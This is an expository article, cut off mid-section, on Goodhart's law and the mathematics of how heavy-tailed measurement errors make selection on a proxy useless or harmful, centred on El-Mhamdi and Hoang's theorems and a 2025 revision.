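# Weak and strong Goodhart's law: how heavy-tailed errors make a proxy useless or harmful

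## Goodhart's law and its four variants, 1975 to 2022

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the remark about monetary policy in 1975. People now apply it to school examinations, research funding, recommendation systems and the training of AI. The usual wording doesn't specify how bad the failure gets. Optimizing a measure that has stopped working may only waste effort, or it may harm the goal the measure was meant to track. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, called these outcomes weak and strong Goodhart, and tied the difference to how often the measure makes very large errors. Earlier writers had mostly asked why measures fail, and their terms are still the usual starting point.

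### From monetary policy to university audits

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, where his work included estimating the demand for money, the statistical relation between the money people hold, their incomes and interest rates. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the relation looked quite stable. The Bank used this to argue for lifting its direct limits on bank lending, which were unnecessary if interest rates moved the quantity of money predictably. A new policy without the limits began in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates implied, and Goodhart's equation broke down within a couple of years of its estimation. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart thinks the new rules encouraged banks to compete for deposits with much better interest rates, which changed the behaviour behind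 the old data. The equation for narrow money kept working. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern abroad, where the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

Goodhart stated his law in a footnote to a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. He wrote that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...", and later called the footnote jocular. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that these regularities are real but depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected.

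The version most people know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the spread of auditing in British universities. In *'Improving ratings'*, Strathern (1997) wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", tightening a line that Keith Hoskin had published the year before. Her wording is catchier than Goodhart's and covers any score that anyone tries to raise, but his is closer to the later mathematics because it concerns what happens under pressure to a relation between two quantities.

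### The goal, the measure and the error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example is the evaluation of scientists. Suppose a hiring committee wants good scientists. Nobody can write down a formula for being a good scientist, so the committee counts citations. Call the quality it wants the goal, G, and the citation count, put on the same scale, the measure, M. The difference is the error, ξ (the Greek letter xi), so that

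M = G + ξ.

The error ξ includes everything other than quality that affects citations, such as the size of the field, fashion, a famous co-author and luck. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume for most of their paper that ξ is independent of G, so good and bad scientists are equally likely to be lucky.

Correlation expresses how closely M follows G, on a scale from −1 to 1. With an independent error it depends only on the noise-to-signal ratio ε, the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. The covariance of M and G is then just the variance of G, while the variance of M is larger by a factor of 1 + ε², which gives a correlation of

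ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²).

If the error is half as spread out as quality, then ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.89, and most people would call the proxy an excellent measure.

The committee keeps only the fraction α of candidates whose citations lie above a threshold, so the relevant correlation is the one among those candidates. A smaller α means stronger optimisation. If quality and error both follow normal distributions (the bell curve), the correlation falls from 0.89 in the whole population to 0.53 within the top 1%. This happens even though nobody has cheated and the errors come from the same source as before. The selected candidates have similar values of M, so luck accounts for more of the remaining differences between them.

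### Light and heavy tails

How far this goes as α shrinks depends on the tails of the distributions, or how quickly extreme values become rare. A light tail shrinks at least as fast as an exponential curve, and a heavy tail shrinks more slowly. The normal distribution is the standard light-tailed example. The most important heavy-tailed case is the power law, in which the density falls as a fixed power of the value.

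The table compares the distributions for errors of a given size, whether positive or negative. Sizes are in units of the median, so half of all errors are smaller than 1 under every distribution. In the power-law column, the density above a minimum size is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the size.

| Error larger than | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the median | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 250 |
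| 10 times the median | 1 in 65 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 20 times the median | 1 in 6 × 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 16,000 |

An error ten times the median size is rare enough to ignore under the normal distribution, but under the power law a committee with a few thousand applicants should expect to see one. The exponential distribution still produces more errors that large than this power law does, and produces fewer only from about twelve times the median. Tail weight describes the far extremes, so data from the middle of a distribution can be a poor guide to it.

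Selection picks out the most extreme values. A very high citation count can come from very high quality or a very large error. If errors are normally distributed, such a count most likely comes from a substantial amount of both, but if errors follow a power law and quality does not, it more likely comes from one huge error.

### Four mechanisms

The best-known classification of Goodhart effects does not use this vocabulary of tails. Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, proposed four mechanisms by which a proxy fails under optimisation, and illustrated them with basketball. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, gave each mechanism a simple model and divided some of them further. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy to collapse. Their basic setting is the same as the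 committee's, with a "regulator" who cannot see G and keeps only the states of the world in which M exceeds a threshold.

**Regressional Goodhart** occurs when selecting for a measure also selects for noise. In the model, the measure M is the goal G plus normally distributed noise, so choosing high M selects partly for high G and partly for high noise, and the goal is predictably lower than the measure suggests. Duke University's *The Regression Effect* explains that a very high score may belong to an even better person who had bad luck or to a lesser one who had good luck, and that there are more of the latter. Measured in standard deviations of quality, with noise of standard deviation ε = 0.5, the top 1% by citations average 2.98 above the mean in M but only 2.38 in quality, and the remaining 0.60 is luck. Garrabrant's example is that height helps in basketball, yet the best player of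 the day was only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good.

**Extremal Goodhart** arises because situations where the proxy takes extreme values may differ from the ordinary ones in which people observed its correlation with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two cases.

- *Model insufficiency.* The proxy leaves out part of the true relationship, a part that is negligible in the observed range. Someone fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher terms are tiny in the data, and selection then moves into the region where those terms matter.
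- *Change of regime.* The relationship itself differs beyond some point a: G = M + x while M is at most a, and G = M + y above it. An instrument that reads wind speed correctly up to its design limit and too low beyond it is one example.

Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, is Garrabrant's basketball case. He needed leg braces to walk.

Garrabrant also gives an abstract example with two correlated normal variables, a proxy and a goal, in which only points inside a large circle around the average are possible. Many points are drawn, and the one with the highest proxy is selected. At first, drawing more points improves both variables. With enough draws, however, the selected point lies near the place on the circle where the proxy is greatest, and there the goal is only average. The correlation found in ordinary data no longer matters because the circle now determines which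 point is selected.

**Causal Goodhart** requires an intervention. For example, someone who notices that height correlates with basketball skill might take up basketball in order to grow taller. Manheim and Garrabrant list three places where a regulator can intervene: a shared cause of the goal and the metric, a link in the causal chain from goal to metric, or the metric itself. A teacher who alters grades intervenes on the metric itself, changing it without affecting how much students learn. Garrabrant's test for this mechanism is whether the problem disappears when one selects cases that already have a high proxy value instead of producing them.

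**Adversarial Goodhart** involves other agents with their own goals. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the regulator's metric is M = G + X, and an agent selects on its own metric, which is its goal multiplied by the same X. If X averages zero, the agent's metric has no correlation with its goal over all states. But once the regulator keeps only states with high values of M, X is mostly positive in the remaining states, so the agent's metric becomes correlated with its goal. A regulator can also create the problem with incentives, as in the (possibly legendary) story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them.

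Garrabrant considers the adversarial mechanism the main one behind Goodhart's original law. Goodhart's recollection fits the causal variant at least as well. The banks were competing for market share, not trying to corrupt a statistic, and the Bank of England's rule change altered the relation.

### How bad does it get?

The taxonomy sorts failures by cause, which is useful because the remedies differ. A better-correlated proxy helps with noise but does little about people who lie. The taxonomy does not measure severity, and Manheim and Garrabrant, who open by describing over-optimisation as the point at which further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful", never separate the two. They call the regressional effect unavoidable because every inexact metric has some noise. Garrabrant ranks it as by far the most benign of the four variants, but does not say how much worse the others are or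 when.

He also advises that when only the regressional effect is present, one should still choose the option with the highest proxy value, because it remains the best in expectation. This is right when the noise is normal. In the committee's case, expected quality rises by 0.8 units for each additional unit of M, however high M is. But this result relies on normal noise, which the simple model assumes and the verbal definition ("you select also for the difference") does not. With heavy-tailed noise the advice can fail, as the later theorems show.

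The same assumption underlies the observation, cited in both taxonomies, that "tails come apart". Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, noted that the fastest servers in tennis are very good players but not the best, and that the richest people are clever but not the cleverest. A scatter plot of two correlated variables tends to form an ellipse, which has no sharp corner, so the point furthest to the right is not the highest one.

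Lewis's toy model makes wealth the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness, independent and equally important. If 10 people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, about 500 are at three. Among those 500, around 11 should be at least two standard deviations up in conscientiousness, while among the 10 there is probably nobody. So the richest person is likely to come from the larger, slightly less clever group. On average, though, the cleverest group is still richer, and someone who must bet on a single person should bet on the cleverest. (Lewis also gives a rule for the expected shortfall, but attaches it to R-squared. It holds for the correlation itself: at a correlation of 0.5, four standard deviations on the predictor lead one to expect two on the outcome.)

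This failure is mild because the chosen candidate is still good, though not the best. Lewis also considered the harsher possibility that more of a good thing eventually does harm, and guessed that such hidden trade-offs are common. He set it aside only because the tails diverge even without it. A reader of the original posting of *Why the tails come apart* (2014) pointed out that if a diagonal line cuts off the top right corner of the plot, the points beyond it can show a negative correlation, an effect known as Berkson's paradox. Selecting for high M = G + ξ makes the same kind of cut on a plot of quality against error. In the committee's top 1%, quality and luck have a correlation of −0.76, but quality and citations still have a correlation of +0.53. A negative correlation between the goal and the error therefore does not by itself make the measure misleading.

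In *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2022) proposed a "strong version of Goodhart's law", which holds that if people optimise a measure effectively, "the thing it is designed to measure will grow worse". He modelled it on overfitting. An engineer who wants an image classifier to do well on new pictures has to train it on other pictures, with a training objective that only approximates accuracy. At first, performance improves on both the training pictures and the new ones. Then performance on new pictures levels off, and if training continues it often deteriorates, even as the training score keeps rising. Sohl-Dickstein says explicitly that the goal ends up much worse than if nobody had optimised at all, which is a stronger claim than that the gap between proxy and goal widens. "Strong" here therefore describes the level of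 the goal, whereas in the 2024 paper it describes a negative correlation among the top candidates.

Sohl-Dickstein extends the idea to schools that teach to the test and to cash bonuses for scientific papers, examples he concedes are "possibly facile". His evidence from machine learning is better, but it does not support a universal law. In his own small experiment, models with 4, 10 and 10,000 adjustable parameters learn from the same ten data points. The smallest model approximates the points smoothly. The one with 10 parameters can fit them only by varying wildly between and beyond them, while the largest fits them all and stays smooth. The harm therefore depends on how the model's capacity compares with the task, and Sohl-Dickstein's remedies include making the model much bigger and stopping the training early. He gives no comparable condition for schools or economies, and leaves it to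 others to work out the mathematics that would connect overfitting to those fields.

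## The 2024 theorems: when more selection is useless and when it is harmful

El-Mhamdi and Hoang state the kind of condition that Sohl-Dickstein leaves open, but for a much simpler setting than a school or an economy. They use the hiring committee model, M = G + ξ with an independent error ξ, in which the committee keeps the fraction α of candidates whose M exceeds a threshold m. The theorems describe how the correlation ρ_α between M and G among the selected candidates changes as α shrinks towards zero. Goodhart's law is weak if ρ_α falls to about zero, and strong if ρ_α becomes negative.

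The labels stand for useless and harmful, but whether selection is useless or harmful depends on the average of G among the survivors. That average and ρ_α don't always rise and fall together, so both are worth tracking through each theorem.

The paper stalled at Google, where El-Mhamdi then worked, because it mentions YouTube among the platforms that optimise clicks and watch time, according to a footnote in the paper. Google's "sensitive topics" review covered research on recommendation systems, and the company declined to comment on the review for Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Two months later Google's research head, Jeff Dean, told staff that the review "is and was confusing", according to Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021).

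### Light tails: a plateau and a slow fade

A candidate whose goal value is g passes the threshold m if its error is at least m − g, so better candidates can pass with smaller errors. If G runs from 0 to 1, the best candidate needs an error of at least m − 1 and the worst needs at least m. Most of what follows depends on how the ratio of their probabilities of passing changes as m rises.

The first theorem assumes a goal spread uniformly over [0, 1] and an exponential error with density λe^(−λx). The exponential distribution is memoryless, so errors larger than x exceed it by 1/λ on average, whatever x is. Once the threshold m is above 1, every candidate needs a positive error to pass.

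- Survivors with a low goal and survivors with a high goal exceed the threshold by the same average amount, 1/λ. Knowing G therefore says nothing about the expected M, and ρ_α is exactly zero.
- The best candidate is e^λ times as likely to pass as the worst, at every such threshold. Raising m removes the same proportion of candidates at every level of G, so the average goal stays where it is.

If the average error is 0.1, for example, the correlation in the whole population is 0.945. The average goal rises from 0.50 to 0.90 as selection tightens to the top 10%, and is still 0.90 in the top 1% and the top one in a million. The label fits here because selecting beyond the top 10% does neither good nor harm.

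It fits less well when goal and error are both normal. The second theorem shows that ρ_α goes to zero in this case too, but very slowly, and for very small α it is roughly

ρ_α ≈ 1/(ε√(2 ln(1/α))).

The hiring committee from the previous section had ε = 0.5 and a correlation of 0.53 in its top 1%. The correlation is still 0.35 in the top one in a million and 0.30 in the top one in a billion. At these three cutoffs, the average quality of the selected candidates rises from 2.4 standard deviations above the mean to 4.4 and then 5.5.

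So selection can still work even when the correlation vanishes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the normal case a "very weak" Goodhart's law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) later introduced the term "benign" for cases where the correlation vanishes but the expected goal still rises to its maximum.

### Power-law errors: the correlation turns negative

In the third and fourth theorems, the goal is still uniform but the error follows a power law, with density proportional to x^(−β) above a minimum value η. β must exceed 3, because otherwise the variance is infinite and the correlation is undefined.

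Power laws have the opposite of the memoryless property. Among errors larger than x, the average excess over x is x/(β − 2), so it grows with x. A candidate with goal g needs an error of at least m − g, and the average score of such candidates, once they have passed, is

E[M | M ≥ m, G = g] = m + (m − g)/(β − 2).

This holds for every g once m is at least 1 + η. The right-hand side falls as g rises because a poor candidate needs a very large error to pass, and very large errors tend to overshoot the threshold by a lot. The worst candidates who pass therefore have the highest scores on average. Among the candidates who pass, M falls by an average of 1/(β − 2) units for each extra unit of G, so the two are negatively correlated.

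How negative the correlation gets depends on β. The fourth theorem gives its limit at the threshold m = 1 + η as the error becomes small compared with the goal. For β above 4 the correlation tends to −1/(β − 2), and for β between 3 and 4 it tends to −√((β − 3)/(2(β − 2))). Both expressions approach −1/2 as β approaches 4, which is the most negative value the theorem gives. The heaviest tails don't produce the most negative correlation because, as β falls, the spread of M among the survivors grows faster than the slope steepens, which weakens the correlation.

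Suppose, for example, that β = 5 and the smallest error is η = 0.1. The goal G can be read as a candidate's percentile rank in true quality. Every score is then at least 0.1 too high, but this shared 0.1 does not affect the ranking. One candidate in 16 has an error above 0.2, and one in 10,000 has an error above 1, which is larger than the whole range of G. The correlation between M and G in the full population is 0.987, so almost anyone would accept M as a measure of G.

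For thresholds of 1.1 and above, the appendix of the paper gives exact formulas, which for β = 5 reduce to

α = (η⁴/3) × [(m − 1)⁻³ − m⁻³]

mean goal = {(m − 1)⁻³ − ½[(m − 1)⁻² − m⁻²]} / [(m − 1)⁻³ − m⁻³].

For example, at m = 2 the bracket in the first line is 7/8, so α is about 0.00003 and the mean goal is (5/8)/(7/8) ≈ 0.71. The table also includes lower thresholds, and the appendix has similar formulas for them.

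| Share kept | Threshold m | Mean goal | Correlation of M and G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | none | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Top 16% | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Top 10% | 1.03 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Top 4.6% | 1.09 | 0.954 | −0.28 |
| Top 3.3% | 1.10 | 0.951 | −0.29 |
| Top 3 in 100,000 | 2 | 0.71 | −0.13 |
| Top 1 in 80 million | 10 | 0.54 | −0.02 |

As the threshold m rises, the mean goal climbs steeply, peaks when about the top 4.6% of candidates pass, and then falls almost back to where it started. At m = 1.1, the best candidate is about 14,600 times as likely to pass as the worst. That ratio drops to 16 at m = 2 and 1.5 at m = 10. At m = 10, every candidate that passes has an error of at least 9, so a quality difference of 1 has little effect on which candidates pass.

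Garrabrant's advice to take the candidate with the highest proxy value fails here. In a pool of hundreds of millions, the highest scorers are barely better than candidates drawn at random, while a random pick from the top 5% has an average goal value of 0.95.

The correlation is a poor guide to when selection starts to do harm. It reaches zero at about the top 10%, when tighter selection still helps, and is already −0.28 at the best possible cut. Raising the threshold slightly removes the candidates just above it, which raises the mean goal as long as those candidates are worse on average than the rest. The correlation, by contrast, depends on the whole group, including a few candidates with enormous scores and mediocre quality. Beyond the best cut, it climbs back towards zero while the mean goal collapses. Someone who saw only the last row of the table might call this weak Goodhart, although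 more than 90% of the earlier benefit has been lost by then.

For log-normal errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang have only numerical results, which suggest that the mean goal rises, falls and rises again. They did not prove this "double descent". Even if it occurs, the mean must eventually return to 0.5, because a log-normal tail is also heavy enough to have that effect.

### An independent error cannot do worse than no selection

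The mean goal in the table falls back towards 0.5 but never drops below it. Selection cannot lower the mean goal in any model where the error is independent of the goal, whatever their distributions. A candidate with goal g passes with probability P(ξ ≥ m − g). Raising g lowers the error required, so this probability either rises or stays the same. Selection therefore gives a better candidate at least as much weight as a worse one, so the weighted average cannot be lower than the plain average.

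"Harmful" in these theorems thus means that further selection destroys gains that earlier selection had made. Sohl-Dickstein's strong version of the law would imply a worse outcome, in which the committee would have done better to hire by lottery. That outcome requires an error that depends on the goal, as in the paper's sixth theorem.

This limits what one can conclude from the strong form, but the loss can still be serious. An organisation that pays for an elaborate measure and selects very hard on it may do little better than if it had chosen at random, which would have cost nothing.

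### When the goal has a heavy tail too

Qualities such as wealth or scientific influence may not have a ceiling. The fifth theorem assumes that the goal also follows a power law, with density proportional to g^(−γ) for g above 1. A smaller γ means a heavier tail, so the goal's tail is heavier than the error's when γ is less than β.

In that case ρ_α tends to 1, and the measure gets better the harder one selects, because an extremely high score is far more likely to come from an extreme value of the goal than from an extreme error. Whether a heavy-tailed error spoils a measure therefore depends on how its tail compares with the tail of the goal.

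When the error has the heavier tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that ρ_α is negative for small α, however slight the difference. This is wrong when γ exceeds β by less than 1. For γ − β between 0 and 2 the theorem gives the correlation as −C times a positive quantity, with C a constant that is supposed to be positive. The proof in the appendix checks the sign of C only for γ > β + 1. For γ = 4.5 and β = 4, the bracket that decides the sign is

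(3.5/2.5) × (3/2) − 3.5/1.5 = 2.10 − 2.33 = −0.23,

so C is negative and the correlation is positive. A little algebra shows that the same happens whenever γ is between β and β + 1.

The appendix's own formula confirms this. The average goal of the survivors in this range grows like m^(1 − (γ − β)). With γ = 4.5 and β = 4, that is the square root of m, so at high thresholds, a tenfold increase roughly triples the average goal. Most survivors pass the threshold because of a huge error, but a shrinking minority have a huge goal value, and those values grow fast enough to keep raising the average.

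The correct condition for strong Goodhart is that γ exceeds β + 1, meaning that the error's tail must be heavier than the goal's by more than one full power. When this holds, the average goal falls back to its unselected value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa's analysis of the same additive model, also requires the error's tail to be sufficiently heavier than the goal's.

### Where to stop

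In their most practical claim, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counterproductive to keep a share of candidates smaller than the noise-to-signal ratio ε, which can be calculated from the overall correlation. Under this stopping rule, a correlation of 0.9 would mean keeping at least the top 49% of candidates (their figure; the formula gives 48%). At 0.99 the minimum is 14%, and a committee that wants to keep only the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. If the rule held generally, almost every competitive selection would be too strict.

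In the worked example ε is 16%, but the mean goal keeps improving until selection reaches the top 4.6%. These figures differ because the paper mishandles the variance of a uniform goal on [0, 1], which is 1/12. It treats this variance as 1 in some places and puts the resulting factor of √12 on the wrong side in others. The fourth theorem also inverts a constant that the appendix gives correctly. The table lists these errors and the correction to the fifth theorem.

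| Result | As printed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential error: share kept where the plateau starts (small ε) | ε√12 | ε/√12 |
| Power-law error: correlation as α → 0 | −α^(1/(β−1)) / (√12(β − 2)ε) | −α^(1/(β−1)) / ((β − 2)ε) |
| Power-law error: share kept at m = 1 + η (small ε) | ε√((β − 1)/(β − 3)) | (ε/√12)√((β − 3)/(β − 1)) |
| Two power laws: condition for strong Goodhart | γ > β | γ > β + 1 |

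With the variance put right, the best cut has a neat form. Let s be the standard deviation of the error, which for this goal equals ε/√12. As long as the error is small and the threshold is below 1 + η, the mean goal among the survivors is approximately

1 − ½(α + s²/α).

The first term in the bracket is the loss from a lax cut, which lets in mediocre candidates, and the second is the loss from luck, which grows as the cut tightens. The two balance at α = s. In the example, s is 4.7%, which matches the peak in the table. The corrected rule would allow a committee to keep about the top 14% at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 4% at 0.99. A correlation of 0.9994 would be enough for the top 1%.

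Stopping at ε is therefore too cautious by a factor of about 3.5. This loses little in the example, since the top 16% still have a mean goal of 0.91. Selecting far too hard loses much more, so there is some reason to prefer a cautious rule if the error follows a power law and the goal has an upper bound.

Outside that setting even the corrected rule can mislead. With a normal goal and a normal error there is no point at which to stop, whatever the correlation. With two power laws the turning point can come extremely late. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot a case with β = 3.5 and γ = 7 in which the strong effect appears only around the top one in 4 million, although they set ε at 1/256. (Their conversion from ε to the smallest error is inverted here too. The curve appears to belong to an ε of about 14%, which makes the rule look worse.)

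A measure with a correlation of 0.99 may thus need a cut at 4% or no cut at all, depending on tails that cannot be inferred from the correlation. Computing ε also requires observations of G, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge nobody has in practice.

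## When the error depends on the goal: the worst case and the 2025 revision

If the error is independent of the goal, selecting on the measure can never do worse than choosing at random. This guarantee no longer holds if bad candidates tend to have different errors from good ones. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that independence "seems implausible", because people usually worry about a proxy that behaves differently in different situations. Such errors don't look much like random noise. For example, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but they would indicate nothing in a world with far more lifelike dummies than humans. Similarly, an expert who reads a research proposal usually judges it soundly, but not if it contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

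Thomas and Kwa had already conceded that error and quality are not independent in real life. They expected complicated plans to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate, so their quality and error would both vary more. Dependence can also help, since some very good work, such as a formal proof, is easy to check. They left readers the exercise of constructing an error that averages zero at every level of quality but still makes the selected plan worse than a random one.

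Suppose half the candidates have a goal value of +1 and the committee measures them exactly. The other half have a goal value of −1 and an error of +3 or −3, with equal chances. The good candidates all score 1, and the bad ones score 2 or −4. A committee that keeps the top quarter hires only bad candidates, while a lottery would have given an average goal value of 0. The bad candidates win because their scores vary more, even though the errors are not heavy-tailed.

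The size of the errors limits the damage in such cases. If no error is larger than some amount e in either direction, the top scorer is always within 2e of the best candidate available, so the harm can be unlimited only if the errors are too.

Making a measure more accurate for some candidates can also spoil it, by making the error depend on quality. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. If the error is independent of quality, the average quality of those selected rises without limit as selection tightens. Now suppose the committee measures everyone exactly except the candidates within one standard deviation of average quality, whose errors stay as they were. The average quality of those selected then levels off at 1. Very high scores now come almost entirely from candidates in the middle group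 with large positive errors, because exceptional candidates no longer have errors that can raise their scores.

### Theorem 6: a fall without limit

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove in their sixth theorem that the expected goal can fall without limit even if the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal. Someone who checked the measure for bias and spread among good, mediocre and terrible candidates would therefore not detect the problem.

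In their construction the goal is never positive. Its negative, −G, follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so most candidates are slightly bad and a few are terrible. Half the time the error is a fixed negative number, and otherwise it follows a power law with exponent

β_g = 4 + 1/(1 − g).

This equals 5 for the best candidates (g = 0) and approaches 4 for the worst, whose errors therefore have the heavier tail. (The printed formula for the fixed negative number gives twice the value that a zero mean requires, but this does not affect the tail.) At high thresholds, a candidate with goal g passes with probability

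½ × (η_g/(m − g))^(3 + 1/(1 − g)),

where η_g is the smallest power-law error. Once m is large, multiplying it by ten cuts the best candidates' chances by a factor of 10,000, but cuts a terrible candidate's chances by little more than 1,000. Each increase in the threshold thus shifts the balance towards worse candidates. Terrible candidates are exponentially rare, however, which slows the shift. Working through the integral gives a mean goal of roughly ¼ − √(ln m) at high thresholds. This has no lower limit, but the square root of a logarithm grows extremely slowly.

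The table shows the result for ε = 1, which gives M and G an overall correlation of 0.71.

| Share kept | Threshold m | Mean goal |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | none | −1.00 |
| Top 10% | 0.7 | −0.24 |
| Top 1 in 13,000 | 7 | −1.0 |
| Top 1 in a million | 27 | −1.5 |
| Top 7 in 10²² | 1 million | −3.5 |

The committee does better than a lottery until it keeps fewer than about one candidate in 13,000. After that it does worse, but the decline is so gradual that it would have to keep roughly one candidate in 10¹⁴⁵ to bring the average down to −10. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the outcome as "infinitely bad", which is correct as a limit, but no selection process could get anywhere near that limit in this example. The theorem matters because it shows that selection can do worse than a lottery when the error depends on the goal, which independence had ruled out. How selective a committee can be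 before this happens depends on the kind of dependence. The committee with exact scores for its good candidates was already doing worse than a lottery when it kept the top quarter.

### A recommender that underestimates addiction

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a case in which the error comes from misjudging how people respond. A recommender shows a user one piece of content per round for 100 rounds, and a single number represents each piece. The user's original preference is 0.2, and the first recommendation is 0. After each round, the user asks for a higher or lower number, and the recommender moves in that direction by ω/t, where t is the round number and ω is a fixed step size.

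The user's requests drift towards content they have already seen. The original preference counts as much as 50 rounds of past content in the measure used to choose a recommender, but only as much as five in the true goal, so the user is much more easily influenced than the designers think. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 values of ω from a wide log-normal distribution and scored each one on both the measure and the goal. The correlation between the two scores was 0.8.

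The best candidate on the true goal had ω = 0.31 and scored 56,539 on both the goal and the measure. The candidate with the highest measure had ω = 0.19. It scored 61,099 on the measure, 8% more than the best candidate, but only 986 on the true goal, 98% less. The errors also looked heavy-tailed.

Running the rules by hand for ω = 0.19 shows that the early recommendations are too low, the user gets used to them, and both settle near 0.16. From then on, the user's answers no longer push the recommender towards 0.2. The miss of 0.04 is small, but the loss is huge because the scoring rule gives 100,000 for a perfect match and only about 600 for a miss of that size. (The printed formula adds up the rounds and compares content with the drifted preference, but the reported scores fit an average per round, compared with the original preference.) El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not report the candidates'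 average score, so the loss is relative to the best choice and not necessarily to a random one. They say the simulation is not "compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice", only a sign that one cannot exclude the danger.

They then argue more broadly that very hard selection on test results could be dangerous, even for an algorithm that never learns after deployment. Developers usually test an algorithm on fixed data, but deployment changes the data, because the purpose of deploying it is to change the world. A recommender changes its users, and a trading rule changes the market. Such feedback loops can produce power laws, as researchers have found in growing networks and in finance. The danger could arise if the gap between test performance and real performance also follows a power law. This is the weak step in the argument, because they offer no data showing that power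 laws in the environment lead to power laws in the error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also consider a test score with no extreme values when the real consequences can be extreme. Since ξ = M − G, a huge positive error is then a disaster that the test missed, and the tail of the error is the bad tail of the goal. They call this discussion speculative because their theorems for independent errors do not cover it. The mechanism of Theorem 6 does not carry over easily either, because it relies on errors that give terrible candidates enormous scores, whereas a disaster scores no higher than a success on a bounded test.

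### Four outcomes instead of two

The 2024 labels depend on the correlation among the selected candidates, which can be zero while the goal is still improving. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Adrien Majka and El-Mhamdi put more weight on the expected goal. They define four outcomes by what happens as the threshold rises towards the measure's maximum:

- **No Goodhart:** the correlation stays positive and the expected goal approaches its maximum.
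- **Benign:** the correlation tends to zero, but the expected goal still approaches its maximum.
- **Weak:** the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** the expected goal approaches its minimum.

These definitions change the labels of several earlier results.

| Case | 2024 label | Expected goal under extreme selection | 2025 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal goal, independent normal error | Weak | Rises without limit | Benign |
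| Uniform goal, independent exponential error | Weak | Stays on a plateau | Weak |
| Uniform goal, independent power-law error | Strong | Falls back to 0.5 | Weak |
| Theorem 6 | "Infinite" | Falls without limit | Strong |

Under the 2025 definition, the power-law case moves from strong to weak because 0.5 is well above the goal's minimum of 0. The strong form now requires the error to depend on the goal.

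The new scheme makes clear whether the goal ends up at its best or its worst, but "weak" is now very broad. It includes both the exponential case, where the gain from selection lasts, and the power-law case, where nearly all of it disappears. The 2024 labels separated those two cases. The new definitions also overlap, since anything strong also counts as weak, and the normal case qualifies as both "none" and "benign" because its correlation is positive at every threshold but tends to zero.

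### Normal distributions stay safe, with one condition

Majka and El-Mhamdi then drop independence in two cases. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal with mean zero. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. For large m, the expected goal is

E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The numerator is the covariance of G and M, and the denominator is the variance of M, so the fraction is positive whenever the measure and the goal start out positively correlated. For jointly normal variables, the expected goal at any score is this fraction times the score, so it rises steadily at every threshold, not just in the limit. A proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal therefore never becomes harmful, although the correlation among the selected candidates still tends to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more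 than the error, which guarantees a positive initial correlation but is stricter than necessary.

They also report that a positive covariance between goal and error lowers the expected goal, while a negative one raises it. This holds at a fixed threshold, but a positive covariance spreads the scores out, so more candidates pass. A committee with a fixed number of places should compare cases where the same share of candidates passes. The expected goal then depends only on the correlation between goal and score before selection.

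If the hiring committee keeps its top 1% of candidates, with a = 1 and b = 0.25, their average quality is 2.31 standard deviations above the mean when c = −0.2, 2.38 when c = 0 and 2.49 when c = 0.2. So when the committee keeps the same fraction of candidates, a modest positive covariance raises average quality and a modest negative one lowers it, which is the reverse of the reported effect.

### Heavy tails drive the goal to its minimum

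In the second case the goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so its minimum is 0 and it has no maximum. The error has a minimum η and depends on the goal through

P(ξ > x | G = g) = exp(−g × [(x/η)^(b−1) − 1]).

Here b is the power-law exponent of the error, not its variance. A candidate with a goal value near zero has a good chance of an enormous error, while a candidate with a high goal value has a negligible chance of one. Across all candidates, the errors follow an ordinary power law, with a fraction (η/x)^(b−1) of them exceeding x.

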